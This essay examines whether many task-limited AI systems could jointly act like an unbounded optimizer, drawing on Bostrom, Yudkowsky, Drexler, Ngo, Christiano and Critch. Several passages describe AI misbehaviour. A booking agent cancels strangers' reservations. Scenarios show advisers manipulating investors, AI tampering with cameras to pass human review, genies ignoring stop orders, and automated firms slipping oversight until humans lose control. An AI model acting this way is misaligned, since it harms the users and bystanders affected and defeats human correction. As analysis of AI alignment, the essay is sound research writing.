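# Whether many task-limited AI systems add up to an unbounded optimizer of the world

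## Task-limited systems, sovereigns and the question of what they add up to

A task-limited AI system does a specified job within limits on its scope, resources or running time, then stops or waits for instructions. A sovereign acts on the world on its own initiative, with no set end, in pursuit of broad, long-range goals. The distinction comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. People care about more things than anyone has managed to write down. If a system that books flights or designs a bridge can work safely while accounting for only a small part of what people care about, then much of the difficulty of alignment arises only with sovereigns, and a society could benefit from powerful AI by building only task-limited systems.

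Such a society would probably build many task-limited systems. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has pictured advanced AI in roughly this way, as a large collection of services. The systems might draft contracts, route freight, set prices and screen job applicants, and they would pass work to one another. None of them would be a sovereign. People who accept the distinction between task-limited systems and sovereigns disagree about whether the whole collection would behave like a sovereign, and whether it would then need a sovereign's knowledge of human values.

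### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AI systems into four "castes". An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow example. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. A tool has no goals, just as a spreadsheet adds up a column of numbers without preferring any particular total.

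*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, places the castes on two axes, goal-directedness (how far a system acts on a set of preferences) and oversight (how much continuing say people have in what it does). The guide adds that "sovereign" sounds grander than it is, since an AI that did an ordinary office job and made its own decisions would count as one. A sovereign can therefore be weak, because the word describes who decides.

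Bostrom thought that the castes could all ultimately bring about the same things. An oracle can write step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or even a genie's source code. A sovereign whose goal was to obey the commands people would have given a genie would behave just like that genie. He also saw little value in the genie's apparent stop button. A genie that has made its current command a final goal will ignore an order to stop, so the button works only for failures that were fairly harmless to begin with.

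For Bostrom, the real difference between oracles, genies and sovereigns is which precautions each permits. People can shut an oracle in a box, with a narrow channel for questions and answers. They can also try domesticity, his term for giving a system goals that confine it to acting on a small scale and in a narrow context. Boxing is harder with a genie, which has to act on the world to be of any use, though domesticity may still help. Both precautions are mostly inapplicable to a sovereign.

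The need to understand human intentions and interests also increases in this order, from smallest for an oracle to larger for a genie and very large for a sovereign. Bostrom's reason is that, to specify how a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human one) should behave in general, its makers would have to account for all the trade-offs in all the situations that could arise. They would have to account for far fewer to specify how it should behave in one particular situation.

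The lines between castes are blurry in practice, especially for systems that seem passive. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a language model answering questions is an agent once it interacts with a world that persists between its answers. Its actions are pieces of text, and it has less control over events than a robot would, but this is a difference of degree.

### Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI

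Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on alignment, developed the genie into something closer to an engineering target. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, defines it as an artificial general intelligence that follows a series of limited orders from people. An order is limited if a bounded amount of effort and resources is enough to accomplish it and further effort does not count as further success.

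Arbital often illustrates the difference with the example of painting cars pink. Let $n$ be the number of pink cars in the world. A system that maximizes $u(n) = n$ always has a reason to paint another, while one that maximizes $u(n) = \min(n, 1)$ gains nothing from a second pink car. Even with this cap, a system that maximizes the *probability* of success can go on spending effort forever to raise its confidence that the car is really pink from 99 percent to 99.99 and beyond. Arbital therefore lists "mild optimization", a way of building systems that limit how hard they optimize, among the open problems for task-directed designs.

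The entry gives several reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. The system can ask its user questions before and during the work, if it recognizes when a situation is ambiguous. It needs only enough capability for its task, which ends and is confined to a limited region of space and time. Describing the task safely may also be simpler than describing everything that matters. Telling a system to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but plausibly less hard than giving it "a complete description of normativity in general". The claimed gain is modest, a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" in Arbital's words.

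Limiting an AI system's capabilities creates its own difficulties. Yudkowsky notes in *Limited AGI* that more material and cognitive power is useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire it throughout the system. He also warns that good limits are harder to devise than they look, because a system can often derive a particular ability from more general ones.

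A system that takes orders also poses a political problem, because it leaves its owners in charge for as long as they use it, with the temptations of that position. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* treats this as a reason to want a sovereign eventually, but holds that the safety problems are too severe for the first AGI to be one.

### What a burrito machine can leave out

An objective has value completeness if it includes everything people care about, in the right proportions. An objective that mentions both health and privacy is still incomplete if it would trade away all of a population's privacy to prevent one headache. A missing value is something people care about that a system's specification leaves out or weights wrongly.

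An incomplete objective is more frightening in a sovereign than in a system with a narrow job, because a sovereign acts everywhere and permanently, and can affect whatever the objective omits. In the comments beneath Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about how much a system must know about human preferences. Yudkowsky suggested that a cautious genie might make a burrito perfectly well without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making a burrito was truly the right thing to do.

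That machine has to know what counts as a burrito, and Arbital suggests learning this from examples, with a simple boundary around them that lets in as little else as possible. It must not poison the food, burn the kitchen down or injure anyone at the counter, and it should stay within budget. These requirements already involve a handful of human values. But the specification leaves out friendship, fair trials, the survival of minority languages and what the neighbourhood would lose if the taqueria on the corner closed, and the machine can make a single lunch well without accounting for any of these.

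Three things make the omission safe. The machine's actions hardly touch the things that its specification leaves out. The job finishes, so no pressure builds up on them over time. And the customer, who does care about friendship and the taqueria, supplies the missing values when deciding whether to order another burrito tomorrow. Christiano described genies in nearly these terms in the same exchange, as systems that rely on people's ability to pick short-term steps that lead to long-term value. He added that this must mean the ability of people working with other genies. He also thought the arrangement would quickly become impractical, because it requires human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision, including those people can make only by consulting further AI systems that need supervision themselves.

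However, a small job does not guarantee small effects. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, mention an AI agent that someone asked for a place in a gym class. The class was full, so the agent worked out how to cancel other people's reservations. The order was about as narrow as an order can be, and the missing value was consideration for the other members. Its absence had real consequences because the agent could reach the booking system, which the other members also depended on. Raghavan and Schneier trace the old genie stories to the same gap between the wishes people state and what they intend.

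Even a task-limited system told to keep its impact low needs some knowledge of human values to leave the rest of the world alone. Bostrom observed that its measure of impact has to match human standards of large and small, or it will make bad trade-offs. If impact were measured only by displaced matter, deleting the only copy of a family's photographs would count as a smaller event than moving a sofa. The hope was always that a task-limited system would need much less knowledge of values than a sovereign does, and that seems right for a task like getting someone a burrito.

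### Power, direction and completeness

The worry about large numbers of task-limited AI systems is that together they might form an unbounded optimizer of the world, and would then need a sovereign's values. An optimizer here is a process that reliably moves the world towards states that score higher on some measure. This worry combines three claims that need different evidence.

1. The power claim: together, the systems have great power over what happens in the world.
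2. The direction claim: they push the world in a consistent direction, as an optimizer does.
3. The completeness claim: good results therefore require values as complete as those a sovereign would need.

Weather shows how the power claim can hold without the direction claim. A single storm can flatten a town or ruin a harvest, and climate strongly affects where people live. But nothing in the weather steers towards flattening towns. If a ridge of high pressure diverts a storm from a town, nothing adjusts the storm's course to bring it back.

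A thermostat shows something like direction. If someone opens a window in January, the heating runs longer until the room is back at 20 degrees, and if someone puts a hot stove in the room, the heating cuts out. Reaching the same end by different routes after different disturbances is good evidence of direction. In a passage that *Superintelligence 15* reprints, Yudkowsky describes optimization as hitting a narrow target in a large space of possibilities. The narrower the target and the more varied the starting points, the less likely it is that the target was hit by chance. A chess program has plenty of direction by that standard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses chess as its example of goal-directedness, on the ground that the program prefers winning to losing.

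A process can be directed toward a result even if no part of it has that result as its goal. Bostrom recounts an experiment in which biologists bred flour beetles for small population size by selecting whole groups. The populations shrank, partly through lower fertility and slower development, as one might have expected, and partly through increased cannibalism, which a humane person specifying the goal would have wanted to rule out. No beetle was aiming at a smaller population; the direction came from the selection. A collection of AI systems could in principle have a direction of this kind, with the market or some other process doing the selecting, but whether real collections do is an empirical question.

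The thermostat also shows that a system can have direction without complete values. It responds only to temperature. Fuel bills, dry air and the occupants' comfort don't affect its operation, and this usually harms no one. A system with such a narrow objective need not be weak to be harmless. The automatic controls on Europe's electricity grid keep its frequency close to 50 hertz across most of the continent by raising and lowering the output of power stations. An error there could black out whole countries, yet the controls' objective is hardly richer than the thermostat's.

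Both devices have a set point, a value at which they stop pushing. Both act through a few channels that affect little else, and people can change the setting on both. The completeness claim is much more plausible for a system without these features, whose target has no upper limit, which can affect the things its target omits, and which nobody can adjust. A theorem on incomplete objectives makes part of this precise. But without some such further conditions, it does not follow that a powerful and directed system needs a sovereign's values.

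### What "unbounded" can mean

A system can be limited in scope (which parts of the world it acts on), duration (how long it acts) or resources (how much money, energy, computing power or material it may use). It is "unbounded" if at least one of these limits is absent. A process is unbounded in resources if nothing in its design stops its consumption from growing, even if it is small today and the laws of physics will eventually stop its growth. A system can lack one of these limits and still have the others. For example, a program that times the flashes of a lighthouse may run for centuries while controlling only one lamp.

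A group of AI systems can exceed limits on scope, time or spending that each system obeys. A hundred systems with one narrow job each can together do everything a city government does. A system that shuts down after an hour can first pass its files to a successor that does the same, so the chain can continue indefinitely. If each system may spend at most \$1,000, then $N$ systems may together spend up to \$1,000 times $N$, and the limit per system does not restrict $N$.

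The cap that made the pink-car order safe behaves in the same way. Order $i$ scores $\min(n_i, 1)$, where $n_i$ is the number of cars that satisfy it, so extra cars add nothing once the order is filled. But the total score across a list of orders can rise as high as the number of orders, so it has no ceiling if the list keeps growing.

None of this has to happen. Ten thousand systems that share a fixed supply of electricity have a joint limit on resources, and starting more systems doesn't raise it. If a named official must sign each order, the list can't grow longer than that official can read. A list can also grow without end but have no consistent direction, if the people adding to it want different things from week to week. In the burrito case, the customer wrote the list one lunch at a time and could stop whenever she disliked the results. In an economy full of task-limited systems,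 people would write only some of the orders, and other systems would write the rest.

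## The argument that missing values accumulate as delegation grows

Suppose a restaurant chain hands its purchasing to an AI system. The system orders tomatoes through a wholesaler, whose system chooses among thousands of farms in a river valley, and on each farm another system decides when to run the irrigation pumps. Each system has a narrow job and a budget. Nobody has told any of them about the herons on the river or the village near its mouth, where people drink from shallow wells.

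According to the accumulation argument, omissions like these add up as people delegate more decisions, until the economy as a whole follows whatever its systems can measure. Each of the argument's several steps rests on an assumption that could be false.

### Ten thousand farms on one river

A single farm has good reason to leave the herons out of its controller's specification. Its pumps lower the river by less than a gauge can detect, so paying to find out what the herons need and adding that to the specification would not change the controller's decisions.

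Now suppose that the river carries 50 cubic metres of water a second and that each controller may draw at most 0.01 percent of it, which is five litres a second. If 10,000 controllers all draw their full allowance, they take

$$10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1,$$

or the whole river, and every one of them has obeyed its limit. If the herons need 30 percent of the flow, the trouble begins with farm number 7,001, whose owner has done exactly what the first 7,000 did.

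The combined effect on the river depends heavily on how the limit is worded. If each controller may take 0.01 percent of the water that reaches its own intake, the share left after $N$ farms is $(1 - 0.0001)^N$, which is about 37 percent after 10,000 farms and about 5 percent after 30,000. A shared quota would cap the total regardless of the number of farms, but whoever sets it has to know that the river is worth protecting.

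The argument also assumes that the omissions cause errors in the same direction. If some controllers took too much water and others too little, at random, the errors would largely cancel. The total of 10,000 independent errors of random sign is typically only about 100 times a single error, compared with 10,000 times if they all have the same sign. There is some reason to expect errors of the same sign, because designers tend to omit the same things, those that are hard to measure and earn nothing. But this depends on designers' habits and the laws they work under, so it could be wrong for a given river.

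### How an omission travels

When one system leaves something out, the effects show up in other systems' data. The water utility's system detects a low river at its intake and switches to pumping from wells. An insurer's system detects the falling groundwater and raises premiums in the village. Each system responds sensibly to its measurement, but neither measurement includes any information about the tomatoes.

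The damage can grow along the way only if the systems affected later pass the disturbance on, and they might equally reduce it. For example, a utility that loses its water has a motive to buy the farms' water rights or sue the farms, and either would raise the river again. Whether systems pass on a disturbance or reduce it depends on the particular economy, and we can't infer it from the fact that the systems are narrow.

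The next step concerns the people who used to stand between one job and the next. A human buyer for the restaurant chain had no herons in her job description either, but she could notice dead ones on a visit and telephone the wholesaler. People bring considerations to work that nobody has listed, so when a system takes over the listed duties, the unlisted ones go. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics, treats delegation accordingly as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as of tasks. It lets a delegate optimize an objective $U$ that may differ from $W$, the welfare of the person the delegate ultimately serves, and extends this to chains in which delegates appoint further delegates. For any ordinary measure of distance $D$ between objectives, a chain of $n$ delegates satisfies

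$$D(W, U_n) \le D(W, U_1) + D(U_1, U_2) + \dots + D(U_{n-1}, U_n).$$

The last system in the chain can therefore be as far from what the person wanted as the sum of the gaps at the handovers. That sum is only an upper bound. The gaps can accumulate if nobody closes them, but a system late in the chain can reduce the distance by asking the person or following a law about rivers.

The usual reason to expect people to stop checking the handovers is delay. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes Peter McCluskey, who imagined people breaking the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals and checking that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours to months. He had no realistic example in which the delay was a strong reason to drop the checks, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling.

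Competition then selects among combinations of systems. If sparing the river makes a tomato one cent more expensive, the wholesaler's system moves its orders to farms that don't spare it, and those farms expand. None of the systems aims to dry up the river, just as no flour beetle in Bostrom's example aimed to shrink the population. This step assumes that one cent is enough to move the orders and that some farms are free of the rule that binds the others. A law covering the whole valley would remove the advantage, and so would diners who pay extra for river-friendly tomatoes.

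The final step in the argument is that the whole economy optimizes for the measurable targets. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) states that modern economies optimize what they measure, which for a century has meant things like gross domestic product and shareholder value. It warns that small errors in an objective could cause large distortions once AI systems optimize across many domains. The worry is reasonable, but the paper doesn't explain how this would happen.

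The tomato trade does have direction in the sense that a thermostat does. If drought ruins half the farms, orders move to the other half, and if one valley shuts off its pumps, orders move to the next. But an economy has many measurable targets that conflict. The utility and the fishery lose money when the river falls, so their systems work against the farms' systems. Some targets also have a ceiling, since people can eat only so many tomatoes. For the economy to behave like one optimizer, something has to combine these targets into one. Prices are the obvious candidate, and *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) describes a free market as essentially equivalent to a certain kind of central optimization.

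### Drexler's collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the best-developed case against treating many AI systems as one agent. Drexler proposes a collection of "comprehensive AI services", which includes the service of developing new services. His proposal builds on the claim that these services together could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, but he rejects the inference that such a collection must act like a single agent with a single goal.

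Drexler's argument begins with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it is maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. He points out that these conditions are easy to meet, since a system that never acts meets them, and so does any system that acts only once. A translation program can draw on vast knowledge and still have no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given.

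The theorem also covers only individual agents. There is no standard way to merge several agents' utilities into one, and rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each. A single agent that valued both scores and controlled both choices would have chosen to cooperate in both.

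Drexler adds that users can choose between competing services and can have one service criticize another's proposals, options that a single agent does not offer. Services also cannot easily conspire if they are fixed functions, because a fixed function cannot bargain or adapt its behaviour to suit another system.

These arguments show that a system of services *need not* maximize a utility function, but the report's heading for them claims that it *does not*. When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, one reader objected that the prisoner's dilemma shows only that some groups of agents differ from a single maximizer, and that Drexler would have to show that services are such a group. The objection seems right. But if Drexler is also right that the theorem lets nearly any behaviour fit *some* utility function, finding one that fits an economy would prove little. It would be more useful to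 know whether the economy returns to the same course when something disturbs it.

Drexler concedes in the report that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that evolutionary pressures can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, as they did in our own ancestry. He also expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, but takes some comfort from that because researchers would encounter them early and often instead of confronting a single powerful agent without warning.

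He also argues that hard optimization can make a system safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers have stripped out everything that doesn't help it go fast. Strong optimization for a narrow task likewise removes abilities the task does not need. Drexler says the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and must penalize resource use and side effects that matter to people. Distant effects then add nothing to the score, so nothing in the system works towards them.

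This is true of the pump controllers, which drain the river without aiming to. The penalty for side effects would help, but like any measure of impact, it requires some knowledge of human values. Drexler suggests training models to predict human approval. If asked whether one farm may take five litres a second, a good model would predict that people approve, and it would be right ten thousand times in a row. It could prevent the harm only if someone asked it about all the farms together.

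### Ngo's doubts and Drexler's second look

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that the services would stay separate and bounded. He thought that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

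Ngo argued that complex tasks are hard to divide, using the essay he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Even if a system did consist of modules, he expected modules that had learned how to work together to outperform modules with roles that people could understand. He added that calling each lobe of the human brain a service would not make the brain safer.

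Ngo also expected people to stop making the decisions. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on another's execution of it, the company would have no reason to keep them. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions, possibly with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. They disagreed about how likely it was, since Drexler argues in his report that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

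Another difficulty is that the overseer, which assigns work to the services, is much harder to keep bounded than a translator, because it needs broad knowledge of the world and has to follow complicated plans for as long as they take. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, their real disagreement is about how much performance a company gives up by splitting the job, which neither of them had measured.

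Hanson approached the same question through the size of firms. Economists have long studied when companies make things themselves and when they buy from others. In-house production tends to work better if the work needs tight coordination with the company's main decisions, or if a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars no longer share Marx's expectation that unregulated capitalism would end in a few giant firms. If large AI firms are the danger, Hanson suggests removing whatever favours large firms, such as taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

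This is a good answer to the fear of one enormous agent, but not to the accumulation argument, which also applies to small firms. The valley had 10,000 separate farms, and breaking up a large one would have left the river just as dry.

In 2023, Drexler judged that his abstract model had fitted reality quite well, although he hadn't anticipated how large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) would develop. He had pictured specialized systems, but one general model could supply many different services. He still held that a system of services is not a utility maximizer, but he called the news about language models "far from reassuring" because they can readily play the role of a dangerous agent. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though services had made them less valuable.

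He still thought that optimization makes individual systems smaller and cheaper, but he added that more capable systems attract more demand, so more copies run, use more resources and have more unintended effects. He also expected the system as a whole to tend towards acquiring resources and influence. He called this a tropism, meaning a tendency that selection produces without anyone intending it, much as a plant grows towards light. This is a modest version of the direction claim, although he is the person best known for denying that the collection is an agent. He nonetheless expected such systems to fail more softly than a single agent would, and he thought that misaligned *people* would be the main threat.

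### Christiano's world of measurable goals

The river ran dry because the specifications left something out, whereas the harm in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) comes from the targets people specify. Christiano describes what he expects if researchers fail to align AI systems with what people intend, and he titles the first part "You get what you measure".

If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try different messages and use more of the ones that work. But if you want to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error doesn't work, because you can't measure how well you did after each attempt. Christiano also notes that it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live well. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and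 machine learning widens the gap between these goals and others by searching through a huge number of strategies for raising a measured score.

People now influence the future by thinking and talking about what they want. In Christiano's story, this matters less and less as trial and error produces stronger forms of reasoning. People try to harness that reasoning by setting proxy objectives, which work for a while and then stop tracking the goals they stood for. Companies pursue profit as a measure of value to consumers, but eventually most of the profit comes from manipulation, theft and the capture of regulators. Investors try to spend their gains on improving the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that it's working. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Legislation becomes more effective at seeming to solve problems, and the public becomes less able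 to perceive them.

At first people notice these failures, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. Then the repair work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it over to trial and error too, guided by another easily measured objective. Eventually, large attempts at reform meet resistance from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time and experts can reasonably disagree about whether the new state of affairs is worse than rule by shareholders and corrupt officials. A country that slows down also falls behind economically and militarily.

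*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates the mechanism, in which easy-to-measure goals are optimized well past the point where they still track what people want. The essay expresses doubt that this scenario is likely enough to worry about, but grants that none of its three objections is decisive.

A commenter on Christiano's post wondered whether it described the present rather than the future, since appeals to anything unmeasurable already fail almost everywhere. Christiano comes close to agreeing when he compares the early stages to ordinary corporate lobbying. On this reading, AI speeds up an existing trend, so evidence about whether societies correct such trends matters.

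Another reader expected the problem to solve itself, because people would use AI to improve human reasoning too. This reader was disputing the premise that people's reasoning falls behind, on which the rest of the story depends. A third thought that Christiano's slow decline was unstable. People whose AI was fairly well aligned would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as news feeds that maximize clicks, but people who could no longer undo such harms would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano's replies partly support the third reader's view. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also admitted that the first part of his story was misleading about time, since the period in which people could still change course might look very brief from outside.

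The longest exchange was about robot armies. One commenter complained that the post left readers thinking force would play no part. Christiano replied that he did not expect killer robots in the short term if the only problem is specifying goals. He said designers could probably train systems to do things that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. The commenter pointed out that Christiano had written about AI systems tampering with the cameras. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering involve stages that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize, so this protection would fail only late.

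A more important objection for task-limited systems is that the systems in this part of the scenario aren't narrow. An AI that captures a company's regulators has a simple score, but no obvious limit on its scope or duration. The scenario therefore applies to task-limited systems only if many of them can jointly do what Christiano's optimizers do, and the accumulation argument was supposed to show that they can.

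### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tried to describe how a group can have a direction that no single member sets. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Whoever is in front leads. The walk is robust because it continues after an interruption, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who plays which role. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

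His main story begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other and with factories that can make almost anything. Within a few years these companies form a self-sufficient "production web", and most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Each company's objective is roughly to maximize production in its industry.

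Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Courts can't help much, since antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are doing very well. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. Eventually production uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

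Critch then retells the story with changes. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until stricter countries relent. A fast version takes about two years. It starts with automated organizations that broker deals in a new currency and win people over by giving away houses, at first 10,000 a day. All the versions end the same way. Critch thinks this is because competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop, speeding up whatever produces faster and eliminating whatever is slow, including people.

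Critch doesn't want readers to think of the process as an agent. He says the disaster can be described by its agents or by its process, just as one body can be described by its chemistry or its biology. He wants to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, which is the remedy if the cause lies in the agents, and to reduce the pressure to compete, which is the remedy if it lies in the process. He also notes that some robust processes are good, such as those of organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents.

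One commenter didn't see what the stories added to the ordinary alignment problem, since the management software plainly wasn't doing what its owners wanted. Critch asked for a specific decision that showed this. Christiano, who shared the commenter's suspicion, responded by asking why a company would maximize production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. Like the companies in the stories, an aligned company would automate fully, trade with the others and invest efficiently, but it would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. He argued that competition explains why companies produce a great deal, but not who gets the results. If drinking water ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure it as they did to secure electricity, and an aligned chief executive would explain the problem to the board before it was too late.

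Critch replied that the board would already have told its automated chief executive to stop checking in. Regular meetings keep the system close to what the board wants, but they make the company sluggish. So the board cancels them, over the system's own warnings, while wishing that every other board would hold its meetings. The companies fail to strike a bargain that would let them all slow down, and antitrust law is one of the obstacles. He also objected to treating alignment as something a system simply has or lacks. A number very close to 1 is not 1, he wrote, and 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero. (That calculation fits if a million decisions all have to go right. If mistakes average out or someone corrects them, it doesn't.)

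They also disagreed about how much efficiency would be lost by keeping human values. Christiano thought the loss would be very small, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run, but argued that early on, companies that aimed only to acquire more could quickly outcompete the rest. The first commenter added that people with well-aligned AI systems could ask them to design the missing bargain. Critch was less hopeful, because he expected companies to work on alignment anyway and to neglect bargaining. The exchange improved on the story's version of the argument. The crucial event is now a board's decision to cancel its meetings, so one can ask how often real boards would do that and what would make them stop.

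### Which of the three claims each argument supports

The river example supports only the claim about power. Ten thousand limited systems can have an enormous joint effect, but if a wet spring added more water than their allowances covered, nothing in the controllers would make them drain the excess. Any direction has to come from the competition for orders. The remedy is also simple, because a cap on the total draw protects the herons, and the official who writes it needs to know about one river and very little else that people care about.

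Drexler's report also supports the power claim, but it weakens the direction claim by showing that capable systems do not automatically merge into one maximizer. His later remarks about tropisms partly restore the direction claim.

Critch's stories are the best argument that the systems together have a direction, because the outcome stays the same even when different actors do different tasks. They offer less support for the completeness claim, that the whole would need values as full as a sovereign's. The people in them die for lack of farmland, water and air, and a rule protecting those three things would be short. The companies in the stories lack a way to agree on that rule and enforce it.

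Of these arguments, only Christiano's scenario comes close to implying that the list of protections must be complete. A short list soon fails in his scenario because each new rule becomes another measurable target and then stops tracking what it was meant to protect. But this follows only if proxies go wrong faster than people can fix them, which Christiano assumes rather than shows.

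## The counterargument that human coordination supplies the missing values

None of the pump controllers on the river had information about the herons or the village wells, but many people in the valley did. Anglers saw the water drop, and villagers found their wells dry. The counterargument to accumulation is that no single system needs complete values as long as people choose the jobs, see the results and change the orders when they dislike what they see.

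The people don't need complete values either. No mayor could list everything a city's residents care about, and cities manage without such a list. But a person who knows about an omission needs a way to reach someone who can change the order. It helps that recognizing a harm is much easier than predicting it. A villager who could never have specified a safe irrigation policy can tell that her well is dry. Task-limited systems suit this arrangement because, as with the burrito machine, each new order gives somebody a chance to reconsider.

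### Six ways to correct a machine

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) how purchases can convey some of what people know and want. He argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which half-empty ship could take more cargo this week, and is scattered among many people. Prices let others act on that knowledge. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and tin users everywhere economize without having to know which happened. By the same reasoning, a purchasing system whose only data on tin is its price can still respond to what thousands of strangers know and want.

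However, a price reflects only what people are able and willing to pay for. Herons can't pay for anything, and river water that nobody owns has no price. Hayek's buyers were also people, whereas *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents buy things for people. The agents' mistakes can leave people with goods they want less than others on offer, and can also move prices away from what people want. Prices aren't affected if each buyer is too small to move them and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or if a third party manipulates them, a rising price may no longer mean that people want more of the product.

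Managers know what an organization is trying to do and where its jobs conflict. The restaurant chain's manager remembers which tomato supplier let her down last August, and she knows the board would not want a newspaper story about dead herons. She can also see that the purchasing system is buying from the driest valley in the country while the advertising system advertises river-friendly salads. But she works for the chain, and she may not care about harms that cost it nothing.

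Professional judgement partly makes up for this, because engineers, doctors and auditors have duties that their clients can't waive. They also know when a rule doesn't fit a case. They learned most of this through practice and would struggle to write it down. A hydrologist might refuse to certify the pumps because the only gauge on the river is upstream of the farms.

People who never bought a tomato can object in court to how farmers grow them. The law contains judgements from earlier disputes about what neighbours owe each other, and liability can make a farm pay for a harm that nobody listed in advance. People need neither money nor an injury to vote, so voters can protect a river they will never visit. But an election combines thousands of questions into one choice every few years, so the result reveals very little about what voters think of any particular pump.

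People can also refuse. Workers strike, customers boycott a brand and soldiers disobey orders. Refusal shows how strongly people object even when they can't explain exactly why, but it has force only if someone needs their cooperation.

These channels overlap, which accounts for much of the counterargument's appeal. A value is lost only if every channel misses it, so six weak channels can be strong together, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

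### What a contract leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares the reward that designers give an AI system to an employment contract. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, and because some terms would cost too much to write or be impossible to prove in court. In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the terms that the contract lacks.

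This supports the counterargument in one respect, since people have always worked under incomplete instructions and economies have functioned anyway. But the worker fills the gap before the vase breaks, while the robot's owner changes the reward only afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could do what the worker does, which would put a good deal of knowledge about human norms back into the machine. A narrow system without that knowledge leaves people to correct its mistakes after the event, which works less well when the damage is harder to repair, as with a river.

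Hadfield and Koh regard such gaps as inevitable and treat how an agent handles them as a design choice. The agent can guess what its user would want, or it can stop and ask. Asking protects more values but takes up people's attention, a problem Christiano warned about with genies.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that people can keep up. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they distinguish inventing new methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting organizations to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to find and fix what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist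 of specifying jobs for AI systems and monitoring the results. They think audits, fail-safes and restricted permissions can limit what a system does whatever its objective, so control doesn't depend on giving it the right values.

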